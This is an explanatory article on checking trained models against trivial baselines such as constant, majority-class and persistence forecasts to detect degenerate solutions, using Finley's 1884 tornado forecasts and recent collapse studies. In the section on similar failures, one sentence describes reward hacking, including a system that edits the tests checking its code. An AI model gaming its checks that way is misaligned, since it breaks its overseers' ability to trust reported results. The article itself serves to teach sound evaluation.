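# Measuring trained models against trivial baselines to detect degenerate solutions

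## How a model can score well while ignoring its input

A trivial baseline is a prediction rule that makes no learned use of its input. It may always give the same answer, repeat the last observed value, guess at random or, in tasks that call for action, do nothing. Researchers compare trained models with these baselines because training sometimes produces a degenerate solution, which is a model that has not learned the intended task and whose behaviour a trivial rule can reproduce. Such a model can still have a low error or a high score, so neither measure alone shows whether a model has learned the task.

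### Loss, metric and test data

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a patient's record or a month of temperatures, and returns a prediction. To train it, developers collect examples with known correct answers, called targets, and choose a loss, a formula that gives a higher number the worse a prediction is compared with its target. An optimisation program then changes the parameters in small steps, each intended to lower the average loss over the examples. This procedure doesn't require the model to use its input. Most neural networks contain parameters called bias terms, which add a fixed amount whatever the input is, so the model can easily learn to give the same answer for every input.

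During training, networks often go through a stage of giving nearly the same answer for every input. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, trained several kinds of network to sort items into nested categories. Early in training, the outputs were almost the same for every item and close to the average of the targets. The optimal constant solution is the single answer with the lowest average loss over the data, and Rubruck and colleagues proved that linear networks with bias terms must approach it first. Human volunteers who learned the same task over three days showed a similar early phase. The networks in these experiments went on to learn the categories, but a network may stay at the constant solution if its training stalls or its inputs carry little information about the target.

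A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model has learned a general pattern, since a large model can memorise them. Developers therefore hold back part of the data as a test set. rafalab's *Evaluation metrics*, a chapter of an online data science textbook, says the developer pretends not to know the outcomes in the test set until the model is finished. The essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this split as the one trick the whole field depends on.

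Comparing training error with test error can reveal memorisation, but not that a model predicts the same value for every input. A model that always predicts the average of the training targets has not memorised any example, so its error on new cases from the same source will be about the same as its training error. A developer who checks only that the two errors agree will find nothing wrong.

Developers often judge a model by a metric different from the loss they trained it on, such as accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy makes a poor training loss because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the slope that the optimiser needs to follow is zero almost everywhere. An answer on the PyTorch forum, to the question *What is a difference between Loss Function and Evaluation Matrix*, gives this as the reason for training on a smooth substitute.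 The constant prediction with the lowest loss can differ from the one with the best metric score, and anyone checking for a degenerate solution needs to know both.

### The best constant for each loss

Take squared error first. Let the targets be y₁ to yₙ, with mean ȳ, and let the model answer c every time. Write each error yᵢ − c as (yᵢ − ȳ) + (ȳ − c), then square and average:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − c)² = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² + (2/n)(ȳ − c) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ) + (ȳ − c)²

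= (variance of the targets) + (ȳ − c)²

The middle term is zero because deviations from the mean sum to zero. The sum of the other two terms is smallest at c = ȳ, so the mean is the best constant prediction, and its loss is the variance of the targets.

The constant c that minimizes average absolute error is the median of the targets. Raising c slightly moves it closer to every target above it and further from every target below it, so the average error keeps falling until as many targets lie below c as above. Suppose five days bring 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 millimetres of rain. Always forecasting the mean, 4, gives a lower average squared error than always forecasting the median, 2 (26 against 30), but a higher average absolute error (4 against 3.2).

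Many models predict the probability of an event instead of a quantity. One common loss for them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The derivation above still applies, so the best constant forecast is the mean outcome. This mean is the base rate, the share of all cases in the data in which the event happened, regardless of input. The other common loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With base rate π and constant forecast p, its average is −π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p), and setting the derivative to zero gives p = π again.

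Accuracy is the simplest case. A fixed label is right as often as that label occurs, so the best constant is the majority class.

| Loss or metric | Best constant answer | What that constant scores |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean of the targets | Variance of the targets |
| Absolute error | Median of the targets | Average distance from the median |
| Brier score | Base rate π | π(1 − π) |
| Log loss | Base rate π | −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π) |
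| Accuracy | Most frequent class | Share of that class |

The last column shows why raw scores mislead. If an event happens one time in ten, a constant forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.09, which looks close to the perfect score of 0, and a constant "no" is 90% accurate. A milder imbalance can mislead too. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the evaluation guide of a widely used software library, includes an example in which a classifier has to tell one species of iris from two others. The first attempt gets 63% of the test flowers right, while a "dummy" classifier that always gives the most frequent label gets 58%. Changing one setting in the real classifier raises its accuracy to 94%, which suggests that the first model had made little use of the information in the flowers' measurements.

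Meteorologists have long had names for rules of this kind. Climatology is the forecast that always gives the long-run average or base rate. Persistence is the forecast that the next value will equal the last one, for example that tomorrow's temperature will be the same as today's. Unlike climatology, persistence uses the most recent observation, and it can be hard to beat where conditions change slowly. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, therefore hesitate to call it unskilful, but describe it as a simple strategy that any forecasting system should improve on.

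A constant prediction can also beat a well-informed forecaster if the metric does not suit the quantity being predicted. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and predicted the true expected value each day, while a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). Predicting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and a few very large prices pulled the expected value well above the median. When the informed forecaster used the same knowledge to predict the median instead, its absolute error fell to 0.86, below the pessimist's. A model that fails to beat a constant may therefore have learned to predict the mean but been scored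 on a metric that favors the median.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the best-known case of a constant forecast beating a forecaster, which dates from 1884. In an experiment in tornado prediction, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps stated twice a day from March to May whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He then published the percentage of his forecasts that had proved correct. Pooled over the three months, it was 96.6%.

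| | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (tornado forecast and observed) | 28 | 0 |
| False alarms (forecast, not observed) | 72 | 0 |
| Misses (observed, not forecast) | 23 | 51 |
| Correct "no tornado" forecasts | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% |

G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal within two months. A person who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 98.2% of the time and would have made 51 mistakes, compared with Finley's 95. Gilbert wrote that the "serious fallacy" was to assume that forecasting a tornado and forecasting none were equally difficult. Tornadoes occurred on fewer than 2% of occasions, so almost any "no" was bound to be right.

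Gilbert proposed leaving the easy correct negatives out of the count and then subtracting the hits expected by chance. He did not conclude that the forecasts were worthless. If Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, he could have expected about two to coincide with a tornado, but 28 did. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, repeats the comparison with random forecasts and finds that Finley's had "some real skill".

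Other critics analyzed the table differently. The philosopher C. S. Peirce compared how often Finley gave a warning when a tornado followed (55% of the time) with how often he gave one when none did (2.6%). The mathematician M. H. Doolittle thought it was a mistake to average over two such different kinds of forecast at all, and that correcting the average for chance only made it harder to see that the average was worthless.

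Probably the most useful idea for this subject comes from the meteorologist Wladimir Köppen, who argued that if forecasts contain information, different weather should follow opposite forecasts. He tested this on two sets of temperature predictions for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. Among predictions made a month ahead, cold weather followed 50% of the "warm" forecasts and 54% of the "cold" ones, so the forecasts barely distinguished cold weather from warm. Among daily predictions, the figures were 8% and 95%.

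Finley's forecasts pass Köppen's test. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, compared with a base rate of 1.8%. A district under a warning was therefore about thirty times as likely to have a tornado as one without. The constant forecast cannot make this distinction because it puts every district on every day into the same group.

Accuracy did not reflect this because, even after a warning, a tornado was less likely than not. Someone who knew Finley's forecasts and wanted only to be right as often as possible would still have said "no tornado" every time, so the information in the warnings could not improve accuracy. It does improve a score for probabilities. If Finley's two answers are restated as probabilities, 28% after a warning and 0.9% otherwise, their Brier score is 0.0153, against 0.0179 for a constant forecast of the base rate (lower is better).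 This comparison slightly favours the warnings, because the probabilities come from the same data that they are scored on, but with 2,803 cases the effect is far too small to account for the gap.

Whether the warnings were worth having is a separate question. In 1890 Nichols, another contributor to the debate, pointed out that a probability too low to justify an ordinary forecast might well justify a tornado warning, because much more depends on the warning. A forecast can also be nearly always correct but of little value to anyone. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide written by meteorologists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

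Finley's 96.6% was worse than the score of a rule that ignored the weather, but his forecasts held information that the rule lacked. Gilbert's constant was the right comparison for testing the claim Finley had published, but not for deciding whether he knew anything about tornadoes. The same difficulty arises with any trained model and any score, because we have to decide what to compare with what before we can conclude from the score that the model learned something.

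## What makes a solution degenerate

Whether a model counts as degenerate depends on three choices that an evaluator should make before looking at the model's answers. The first is the task, which consists of the inputs, targets and test cases. The second is the information they want to test, such as the information a weather map gives about the next day's tornadoes. The third is a class T of trivial rules, none of which makes any learned use of that information.

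### A definition with a tolerance

A trained model f is degenerate, with tolerance ε, if at least one rule g in T satisfies

D(f, g) ≤ ε

where D measures how far the model's answers on the test cases differ from the rule's. For numerical predictions, D can be the average squared difference between the two sets of answers, divided by the variance of the targets. The evaluator must name the rules first, because anyone who may pick a rule afterwards can always find one that matches, if only a copy of the model.

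The tolerance exists because trained models seldom collapse exactly. *SADL* (2026) examines collapse in representations, the lists of numbers a network computes from its inputs. In that setting, exactly constant representations are less common than ones that vary very little or only in a few directions.

For labels, the obvious choice of D is the share of cases on which the model and the rule disagree, but this works badly when one label is rare. Finley warned of a tornado on 100 of 2,803 occasions, so he disagreed with the constant "no tornado" only 3.6% of the time. With a tolerance of 10%, his forecasts would count as degenerate, although they held real information. *Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that avoids this problem. It adds up, across the true classes, the share of each class's cases on which the model departs from the constant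 answer. In the paper's worked examples, a sum below 0.1 counts as near-collapse. Finley's shares are the two that Peirce compared, 55% and 2.6%, which add up to 0.58, far above that limit.

D compares answers, not scores, so a forecaster can lose to a constant, as Finley did, without being degenerate.

### Four causes

**The trivial answer has the lowest possible loss.** This happens in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels by predicting one part of its data from another. In many such systems an encoder f turns each input into a vector, and a predictor h has to guess the vector of a related input x′, such as the next frame of a video, from the vector of x. With squared error, the loss is

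L(f, h) = E‖h(f(x)) − f(x′)‖²

The loss L cannot fall below 0 because its terms are squares. If the encoder and predictor both return the same vector c for every input, every term becomes ‖c − c‖² = 0, so L = 0 and the constant encoder is a global minimum. The proof depends on the network producing its own targets. If the targets were fixed and differed from one another, a constant output would leave a loss at least as large as their variance.

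Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, observed collapse in image classifiers that learned a vector for each class label as well as for each image. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept falling and the label vectors moved closer together. If all the label vectors merge, accuracy drops to chance, but if only two merge, the network loses only the distinction between those two classes. In a simplified mathematical version of the system, collapse did not occur when every example fitted its class, but a small fraction of examples that did not fit was enough to cause it.

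A common remedy is stop-gradient, which holds the target vector fixed when computing each update. Hong (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, proves that the constant encoder is still a global minimum with stop-gradient, for a loss based on the angle between vectors. Stop-gradient changes the slope that the optimiser follows, but not the value of the loss for any given network. Hong also trained small networks on handwritten digits with and without stop-gradient. The loss reached its minimum of −1.000 without it, compared with −0.926 with it. Without it, the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary, fell from 17.1 to 4.0, and the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the network's internal states fell from 87% to 60%. On small colour photographs, the rank fell from 21.0 to 2.1, but the classifier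 did no worse. Hong ran each setting only once, so small differences mean little, but the drop in rank is large on both datasets.

Another of Hong's runs shows why T should contain more than constants. The network had to predict the current patch of the image instead of the next one, so it could copy its input. The loss again reached −1.000 and the digit classifier scored only 50%, yet the vectors kept an effective rank of 14.6. This network matches a copying rule but no constant rule.

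Developers can also change the loss. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) adds a penalty when any coordinate of the vectors varies too little across inputs. A constant encoder then has a loss of λ(γ − √δ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, γ is the desired spread and δ is a small numerical constant. The penalty rules out the constant encoder as a global minimum only if other network weights give a lower total loss, which is easier when λ is large.

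When the signal is weak, always predicting the overall mean is nearly optimal. The target can be written as y = μ(x) + noise, where μ(x) is the average outcome for cases with input x. The variance of y is the variance of μ plus the variance of the noise, and R² is the share that comes from μ. Always predicting the overall mean gives a squared error of Var(y), while the best possible predictor, μ(x), gives (1 − R²)Var(y). If R² is 0.01, knowing μ perfectly lowers the loss by only 1%, and the standard deviation of the best predictions is a tenth (√0.01) of the standard deviation of the outcomes.

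Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, used large pre-trained models to forecast the hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks and got almost flat forecasts. When they used the same procedure to forecast the same stocks' trading volume, which is much more predictable, the flatness largely disappeared. This suggests that the flatness came from the choice of target rather than a defect in the models.

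A weak signal also makes the tolerance hard to set. When R² is 0.01, the ideal forecast lies at a distance D of 0.01 from the constant mean, so with a tolerance of 0.05, even the best possible model would count as degenerate. The evaluator needs a tolerance well below R² and has to check whether the small movements in the forecast follow the outcome. In the stock experiment, they mostly didn't follow it, since the forecasts ranked the stocks poorly against each other. Weak signal alone can't explain the poor ranking, because shrinking a set of forecasts doesn't change their order. Wan and colleagues attribute it to losses that score each stock separately. They construct an example with two series in which the squared error stays at 1.40 while the expected correlation between forecasts and outcomes across the series ranges from 0.03 to 0.37.

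**Training stops at a poor local minimum.** Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If every unit in one layer outputs zero on every training example, the later layers always receive the same signal and the network gives the same answer for every example. Small changes to that layer's weights leave its units at zero, so the optimiser has no slope to follow in adjusting them. It can still adjust the bias terms in later layers, which moves the answer to the mean of the targets. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, proved that this state is a local minimum. They also proved that a better solution exists if the first layer has at least three units and some input has an average target different from the overall average. Their construction combines three units into a spike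 that equals 1 at that input and 0 at all the others, which lets the network give that input a different answer.

A network can also get stuck temporarily. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, whose loss stays level early in training, then suddenly improves. During the plateau, they often solve part of the task, but they tend to repeat the same output symbol, and their representations at different positions become nearly parallel.

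**Accuracy can favour a trivial answer.** Mattioli and colleagues trained models to predict whether working adults in the United States earn more than $50,000 a year, using vectors that a language model produced from each person's census record. They trained the models on data from California and tested them in other states and Puerto Rico. In one family of 203 models, 125 predicted the lower income for everyone or almost everyone in both California and Puerto Rico. Predicting the lower income for everyone is 89.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Four networks with settings that had worked well in earlier research, each using a different language model's vectors, scored between 66.6% and 90.1% there, and only one beat that constant prediction. Two of the other three scored 86.5% and 88.0%, so selecting by accuracy would rank them below a model that always predicts the lower income. On macro F1,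 which gives both income groups equal weight, those two networks score about 0.70, while the constant prediction scores 0.47.

These causes can also combine. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the fitness of variants of the enzyme amylase, tested them on variants with mutations in other positions, and compared ways of choosing one network out of 48. A rule that preferred networks with low internal activity gave a lower test error than the usual choice by validation error in all 20 repetitions. But its median pick had 99.8% of its hidden units dead, and the squared error matched that of always predicting the training mean. In 14 repetitions the chosen network could not rank the variants at all. Poor training had produced the dead networks, and squared error then favoured them because almost no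 network did better. In 18 of the 20 repetitions, no network that passed a later check for dead units and constant output beat the training mean.

That check also shows why a tolerance is needed. When Nagarsekar and colleagues removed only the networks with nearly constant predictions, the false advantage remained. It disappeared once they also removed networks with more than half their units dead.

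### Similar failures

Several other terms in machine learning, some of which contain the word "collapse", describe failures that only partly overlap with degenerate solutions.

Underfitting is any failure to capture a pattern in the data. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship underfits, but it is not degenerate, because its predictions depend on the input and no constant can reproduce them. A model can also be degenerate without underfitting, as when it predicts the mean of an unpredictable target.

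In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, as when a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them. The classifier has learned something about its input, and reproducing its predictions would take another fitted model that sees only the background. In reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, for example by editing the tests that check its code. This may take considerable skill, and the result is a degenerate solution only when the exploit is trivial, as when an agent learns to do nothing because every action carries a penalty.

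In mode collapse, a generative model produces only a few kinds of output, such as variations on the same handful of faces. This is degenerate only in the extreme case where the model gives the same output for every input. Posterior collapse occurs in variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a random code and rebuild the input from it. The code ends up with the same distribution for every input and so carries no information about the input, although the rest of the network may still generate plausible data. The evaluator therefore has to decide which part of a system to compare with T. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) separates encoder collapse from predictor collapse in a model that predicts a mixture of possible futures. The encoder may map different inputs to nearly the same state. Even if the encoder works, the predictor may use only one or two of its possible futures, or the spread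 of a single one may collapse.

Model collapse usually means the gradual loss of rare cases when developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones. Each model may still respond to its input. Mattioli and colleagues, however, use the term for a single model that always predicts one class.

Neural collapse is not necessarily a fault. Late in the training of a good classifier, the representations of all the examples in a class converge to one point, while the points for different classes stay well apart, so the network loses only variation it doesn't need. Rangamani and Unal found a similar effect in networks that predict numbers (*Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, 2026), where representations in the last few layers vary in about as many directions as the target has dimensions. In a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, that is a single direction, which lines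 up with age. A low effective rank can therefore mean that a network has learned its task, and the checks for collapse in a later section have to allow for this.

### Is the model, the data or the task at fault?

A model can meet the definition without anything being wrong with it. To find the fault, it helps to know whether the input held information that the model could have used. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures this relative to a family V of predictors, such as all networks of a certain design:

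I(X → Y) = H(Y | no input) − H(Y | X)

Here H is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach, first without the input and then with it. An example in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) distinguishes this quantity from a model's performance. Two systems predict a fair binary outcome from an input that determines it. Both have one bit of information available, but the first is always right and the second is wrong half the time. The second system's errors come from a fault in the system rather than in the data.

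Suppose a price is a martingale, which means that its expected future value, given everything known today, is today's price. A random walk is the standard example. Squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the expected value, so the best forecast for every future step is the last price. Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, concludes that a flexible model with enough data should end up making this forecast. If T includes persistence, such a model is degenerate even though its forecast is optimal. Past prices contain nothing that would improve the forecast, so no model can do better on average at this task. Another task on the same prices may still be worthwhile, because the size of price movements is more predictable than their direction.

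A model that departs from the trivial rule can forecast exchange rates worse than the rule does. Andreoletti trained a transformer on 811 days of euro–dollar exchange rates and compared it with a rule that multiplies the last price by one fitted number, which is nearly the same as persistence. The transformer's average squared error was 1.71 times as large, and it did worse in about 92% of the test windows. An evaluator who valued non-degenerate behaviour for its own sake would have picked the worse forecaster. The study tested only one model on one currency pair with little training data, so it does not show that the rate is impossible to forecast.

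The second hard case is a model that predicts the base rate because its input carries no information about the target. The problem is in the data, and no model could do better. This case is hard to recognise because a better fit to the training data is little evidence that the input is informative. Świrszcz and colleagues prove that a solution with a better training fit than the mean exists as soon as one input has an unusual average target. If no two inputs are identical, even random targets meet that condition, and the improved network has only memorised an example.

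*Data Checklist* (2024) estimates usable information by fine-tuning a language model twice, once with the input and once without, and comparing the results. A difference of zero on new data suggests that the input contains nothing that family of models can use. An encrypted message, for example, fully determines the original text, but no practical predictor can read it without the key. The estimate can also be zero because the run with the input got stuck at a poor local minimum, so it makes sense to repeat that run with other settings before concluding that the data is the problem.

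The last case is a model that gives the same answer for almost every input but is informative on the rest. Mattioli and colleagues report such a model, though they don't discuss it at length. A network trained on one language model's vectors was given another language model's vectors for 3,546 people in Alaska. It predicted the lower income for 3,340 of them, or 94%. Of the 206 people it put in the higher group, 179 belonged there. Its accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 61.3% for always predicting the lower income.

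This network is degenerate at a tolerance of 0.1 if we use the plain share of disagreements, which is 5.8%, but not if we use the class-by-class sum, which is just above the tolerance at 0.14. It is more useful to report that the network is usually right when it departs from the constant but finds only 13% of the high earners. In Alaska 39% of people belonged to the higher group, so a model that singles out 6% has to miss most of them. Finley's forecasts were constant on an even larger share of occasions, but tornadoes were so rare that his few warnings still covered more than half of them. The same network reached 74.6% on the same people when it received the kind of vectors it had trained on, so the problem was the mismatch between the two sets of vectors rather than the data.

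## Choosing the trivial baseline

A model can beat one trivial rule just by following another, so the choice of baseline depends on how a model could score well on the task without learning it. Six rules cover most prediction tasks.

| Baseline | What it predicts | What a win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | A label or probability drawn without regard to the input | Answers at chance level |
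| Majority class | The most frequent label in the training data | Accuracy that comes only from unequal classes |
| Training mean | The average of the training targets | Always giving the usual value |
| Persistence | The last observed value | Copying the latest observation |
| Seasonal naive | The value one day, week or year earlier | Repeating a regular cycle |
| Group average | The past average for the same person or place | Recognising the group and nothing more |

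Tests of language models and agents need other trivial baselines, such as a model that sees only part of each question or an agent that does nothing.

Random guessing is usually the weakest of the six. For the event that happens one time in ten, a constant "no" is 90% accurate, a coin flip is 50% accurate, and guessing "yes" at random one time in ten is 82% accurate. Random guessing also does worse with probability forecasts. Numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 have an expected Brier score of 0.33, while a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09, so a model that scores 0.12 beats one unskilful forecast and loses to the other. Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that probability forecasts have no unique benchmark for skill. They suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best score that any unskilful forecast could get.

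In data with a daily or yearly cycle, a model can beat persistence without learning much. A forecast of a solar panel's output six hours ahead will beat it just by accounting for sunset. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), a review of the field, therefore starts with a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the output from the same time on the previous day. It also describes "smart persistence", which carries forward the clear-sky index, the ratio of actual output to the output expected under a cloudless sky. This forecast follows the sun's daily and seasonal course and assumes only that the cloudiness stays the same.

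When the data contain repeated observations of the same people, each person's own average is an important baseline. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) used phone location records to predict daily stress or happiness in two public datasets, with 15 and 31 usable participants. Standard methods seemed to work well, but mostly because they were predicting each person's usual state. For some mood measures, that prediction alone explained more than 80% of the variance across the whole group. A personal average is a trivial baseline here because it uses no phone data, and it cannot detect changes in a person's mood. Yet about 77% of the studies that the paper reviewed compared their algorithms only with a single constant for everybody. The paper proposes reporting "user lift" instead, which is the error of the personal average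 minus the error of the model, calculated for each person.

Differences between places have the same effect. If it rains on 10% of days in one town and 90% in another, a forecaster who always gives each town its own base rate has a Brier score of 0.09 in both. A constant forecast of 50%, the base rate for the two towns together, scores 0.25. The forecaster's score is 64% lower, even though the forecasts contain no information about which days will be wet in either town. Hamill and Juras (2006) warn that several standard measures can overstate forecast skill in this way when meteorologists pool locations with different climates.

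### Rules of a fair comparison

The baseline and the model should be scored on the same test cases. Persistence has no forecast for the first value in a series, and a neural network may need a hundred past values before it can make a forecast. If each method is scored on every value it can predict, only persistence is scored on the early values. A quiet or turbulent start could then change which method scores better.

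The model and the baseline should also be scored on the same metric, and the baseline should be the version that does best on it. A model trained to minimise absolute error should be compared with a baseline that always predicts the median, since one that predicts the mean would be too easy to beat. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, extend this to baselines that combine several naive forecasts. Solar forecasters usually choose the weights to minimise squared error, and Mayer and Yang argue that the weights must be chosen again if forecasts are scored by absolute error. For the Nash–Sutcliffe loss, which hydrologists use to score predictions of river flow, *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) shows that the best climatology across several series is a weighted average of them.

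The choice of metric can change which baseline is hardest to beat. *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks* (Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland, 2022) compared naive forecasts of sunlight at four sites in south-eastern South America. On hourly data, a mixture of persistence and climatology had by far the lowest root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). Plain persistence of the clear-sky index was easy to beat on that metric, but it was competitive on absolute error up to three hours ahead.

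Finally, the baseline may use only information that was available when the forecast was due. If a grid operator needs a forecast this morning for three o'clock tomorrow afternoon, the latest available output for that time of day is yesterday's, 48 hours before the target. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* gives this lag for day-ahead smart persistence. A 24-hour lag would make the baseline unfairly strong, because it would use this afternoon's output, which doesn't exist yet. The same rule limits group averages, because a clinic can't use a new patient's average mood before it has any records of that patient. If the model receives this morning's measurements, persistence should start from them too, which can make the baseline harder to beat.

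### Constants from training and test labels

The rule about available information also applies to the labels used to compute a constant baseline. Suppose the training targets average 10, while the test targets average 12 and have a variance of 4. Predicting the training mean gives a mean squared error of 4 + 2² = 8 on the test set, which is the test variance plus the squared distance between the two means. Predicting the test mean gives an error of 4.

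The training mean is the right baseline for a claim that the model improves on having no model, because somebody could have issued it as a forecast. No constant can have a lower error on the test cases than the test mean, which nobody could have forecast because calculating it requires the answers. A collapsed model that always predicts 11 has an error of 5, so it comfortably beats the training mean without using its input, but it cannot beat the test mean. An evaluator who wants to detect constant models from their scores should therefore also calculate the best constant on the test labels, and describe its error as a bound, not as the score of a competing forecast.

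The training mean and the test mean give different baseline errors even when nothing has changed between training and testing. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) shows that a mean estimated from n training cases has an expected squared error on new cases of (n + 1)/n times the variance, because the estimate is slightly off. The mean of m test cases fits those cases too well, so its expected squared error on them is only (m − 1)/m times the variance. With ten cases in each set, the factors are 1.1 and 0.9, so the choice of labels moves the baseline by about a fifth, but with a thousand cases it hardly matters. Alonso-Suárez and colleagues fitted their solar baselines once on 2019 and once on 2020, the test year, and found only slight differences.

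Out-of-sample R² is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of a constant prediction, so it is negative when the constant has the smaller error. Hawinkel and colleagues use the training mean as the constant. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), a study of investment forecasts, uses the mean of the test window, which holds only four quarterly values for each investor. Its preferred model gains 0.047 in R² over a simpler one with the test mean, and 0.067 with the training mean. The training mean has the larger error, so dividing by it should make the gain smaller, and something else in the calculation probably changed too. Readers can't compare R² values between studies unless they know which mean each study used.

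Probability forecasts give another reason to take the base rate from earlier data. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that if the base rate comes from the test sample, the baseline's score depends on the outcomes the forecaster is predicting. In a small sample, the forecaster may then expect to score better relative to the baseline by reporting a probability they don't believe.

### The most accurate naive forecast

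When several trivial rules are fair, the evaluator has to decide which one the model must beat. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, says forecasters generally accept that they should use the naive method with the most accurate forecasts. A weaker choice exaggerates the model's skill. Murphy observes that most meteorologists had not followed this principle. They still used climatology or persistence alone, although meteorologists had known for more than 30 years when climatology is more accurate than persistence and that a mixture of the two is more accurate than either.

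Two properties of the series determine the errors of the three forecasts. Let yₜ be a stationary series, meaning its mean μ, variance s² and the correlation r between neighbouring values do not change over time. Let zₜ = yₜ − μ be the deviation from the mean.

Climatology always forecasts μ. Its mean squared error is E[zₜ₊₁²] = s².

Persistence forecasts yₜ, and its error is

E[(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ)²] = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2(1 − r)s²

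A mixture gives weight a to the last value and 1 − a to the mean, so it forecasts μ + azₜ. Its error is

E[(zₜ₊₁ − azₜ)²] = s² − 2ars² + a²s² = (1 − r²)s² + (a − r)²s²

The last term is zero when a = r, so the best mixture gives the last value a weight equal to the correlation and has an error of (1 − r²)s². Climatology and persistence are the cases a = 0 and a = 1, so neither can have a lower error than the best mixture.

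| Correlation r | Climatology | Persistence | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

*(Mean squared errors as multiples of s².)*

Persistence beats climatology when r, the correlation between successive values, is above 0.5. At r = 0.5 both have a mean squared error of s², the variance of the series. Mixing them helps most at this point, where averaging the last value and the long-run mean reduces the error by 25%, to 0.75s². The developer of a model with an error of 0.8s² on such a series can truthfully report a 20% improvement on both climatology and persistence, even though the model's error is about 7% higher than that of the simple average.

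Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, explain why persistence falls short. They studied a series with variance s² in which each value is a fixed fraction r of the one before plus random noise. The noise gives persistence a random error of (1 − r²)s², which no forecast can avoid. Persistence also has a systematic error of (1 − r)²s², because unusual values tend to drift back towards the mean, while a persistence forecast leaves them unchanged.

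For forecasts several steps ahead, r is the correlation between values that far apart, so it usually falls as the interval grows. If neighbouring values in Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm's series have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation drops to one half after 3.1 steps, and beyond that point climatology is more accurate than persistence. Far enough ahead, persistence has twice the squared error of climatology. Some evaluators therefore require a model to beat both. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) defines useful skill this way for a partly machine-learned weather model. The model with an error of 0.8s² would pass that test, so by Murphy's argument the test is too lenient.

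The mixture has since become standard in solar forecasting. *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts*, a paper by Yang and colleagues with 33 authors, recommends it for all solar forecasts. It is a demanding baseline, since its root-mean-square error on hourly data from the South American sites was almost as low as that of a linear regression on the last five values. AI weather forecasters have begun to use a similar rule. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) compares its long-range forecasts with "damped persistence", which shrinks the current departure from the seasonal average by an amount fitted on past weather.

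The derivation assumes that the mean and correlation are known and constant. Estimating them from a short record adds some error, and some series, such as random walks, have no fixed mean to return to.

### Trivial or simple?

The weight r must be estimated from data, so the mixture is in effect a linear regression on the last value and belongs with simple baselines more than with trivial ones. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) still counts it as naive, because it needs no training phase and very little history. The classification matters because a trivial baseline tests whether a model learned anything, while a simple one tests whether the task needed so complicated a model. The model with an error of 0.8s² has learned something, since on average it does better than any constant or a copy of the last value, but its complexity has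 gained nothing, since a formula with one coefficient does better still.

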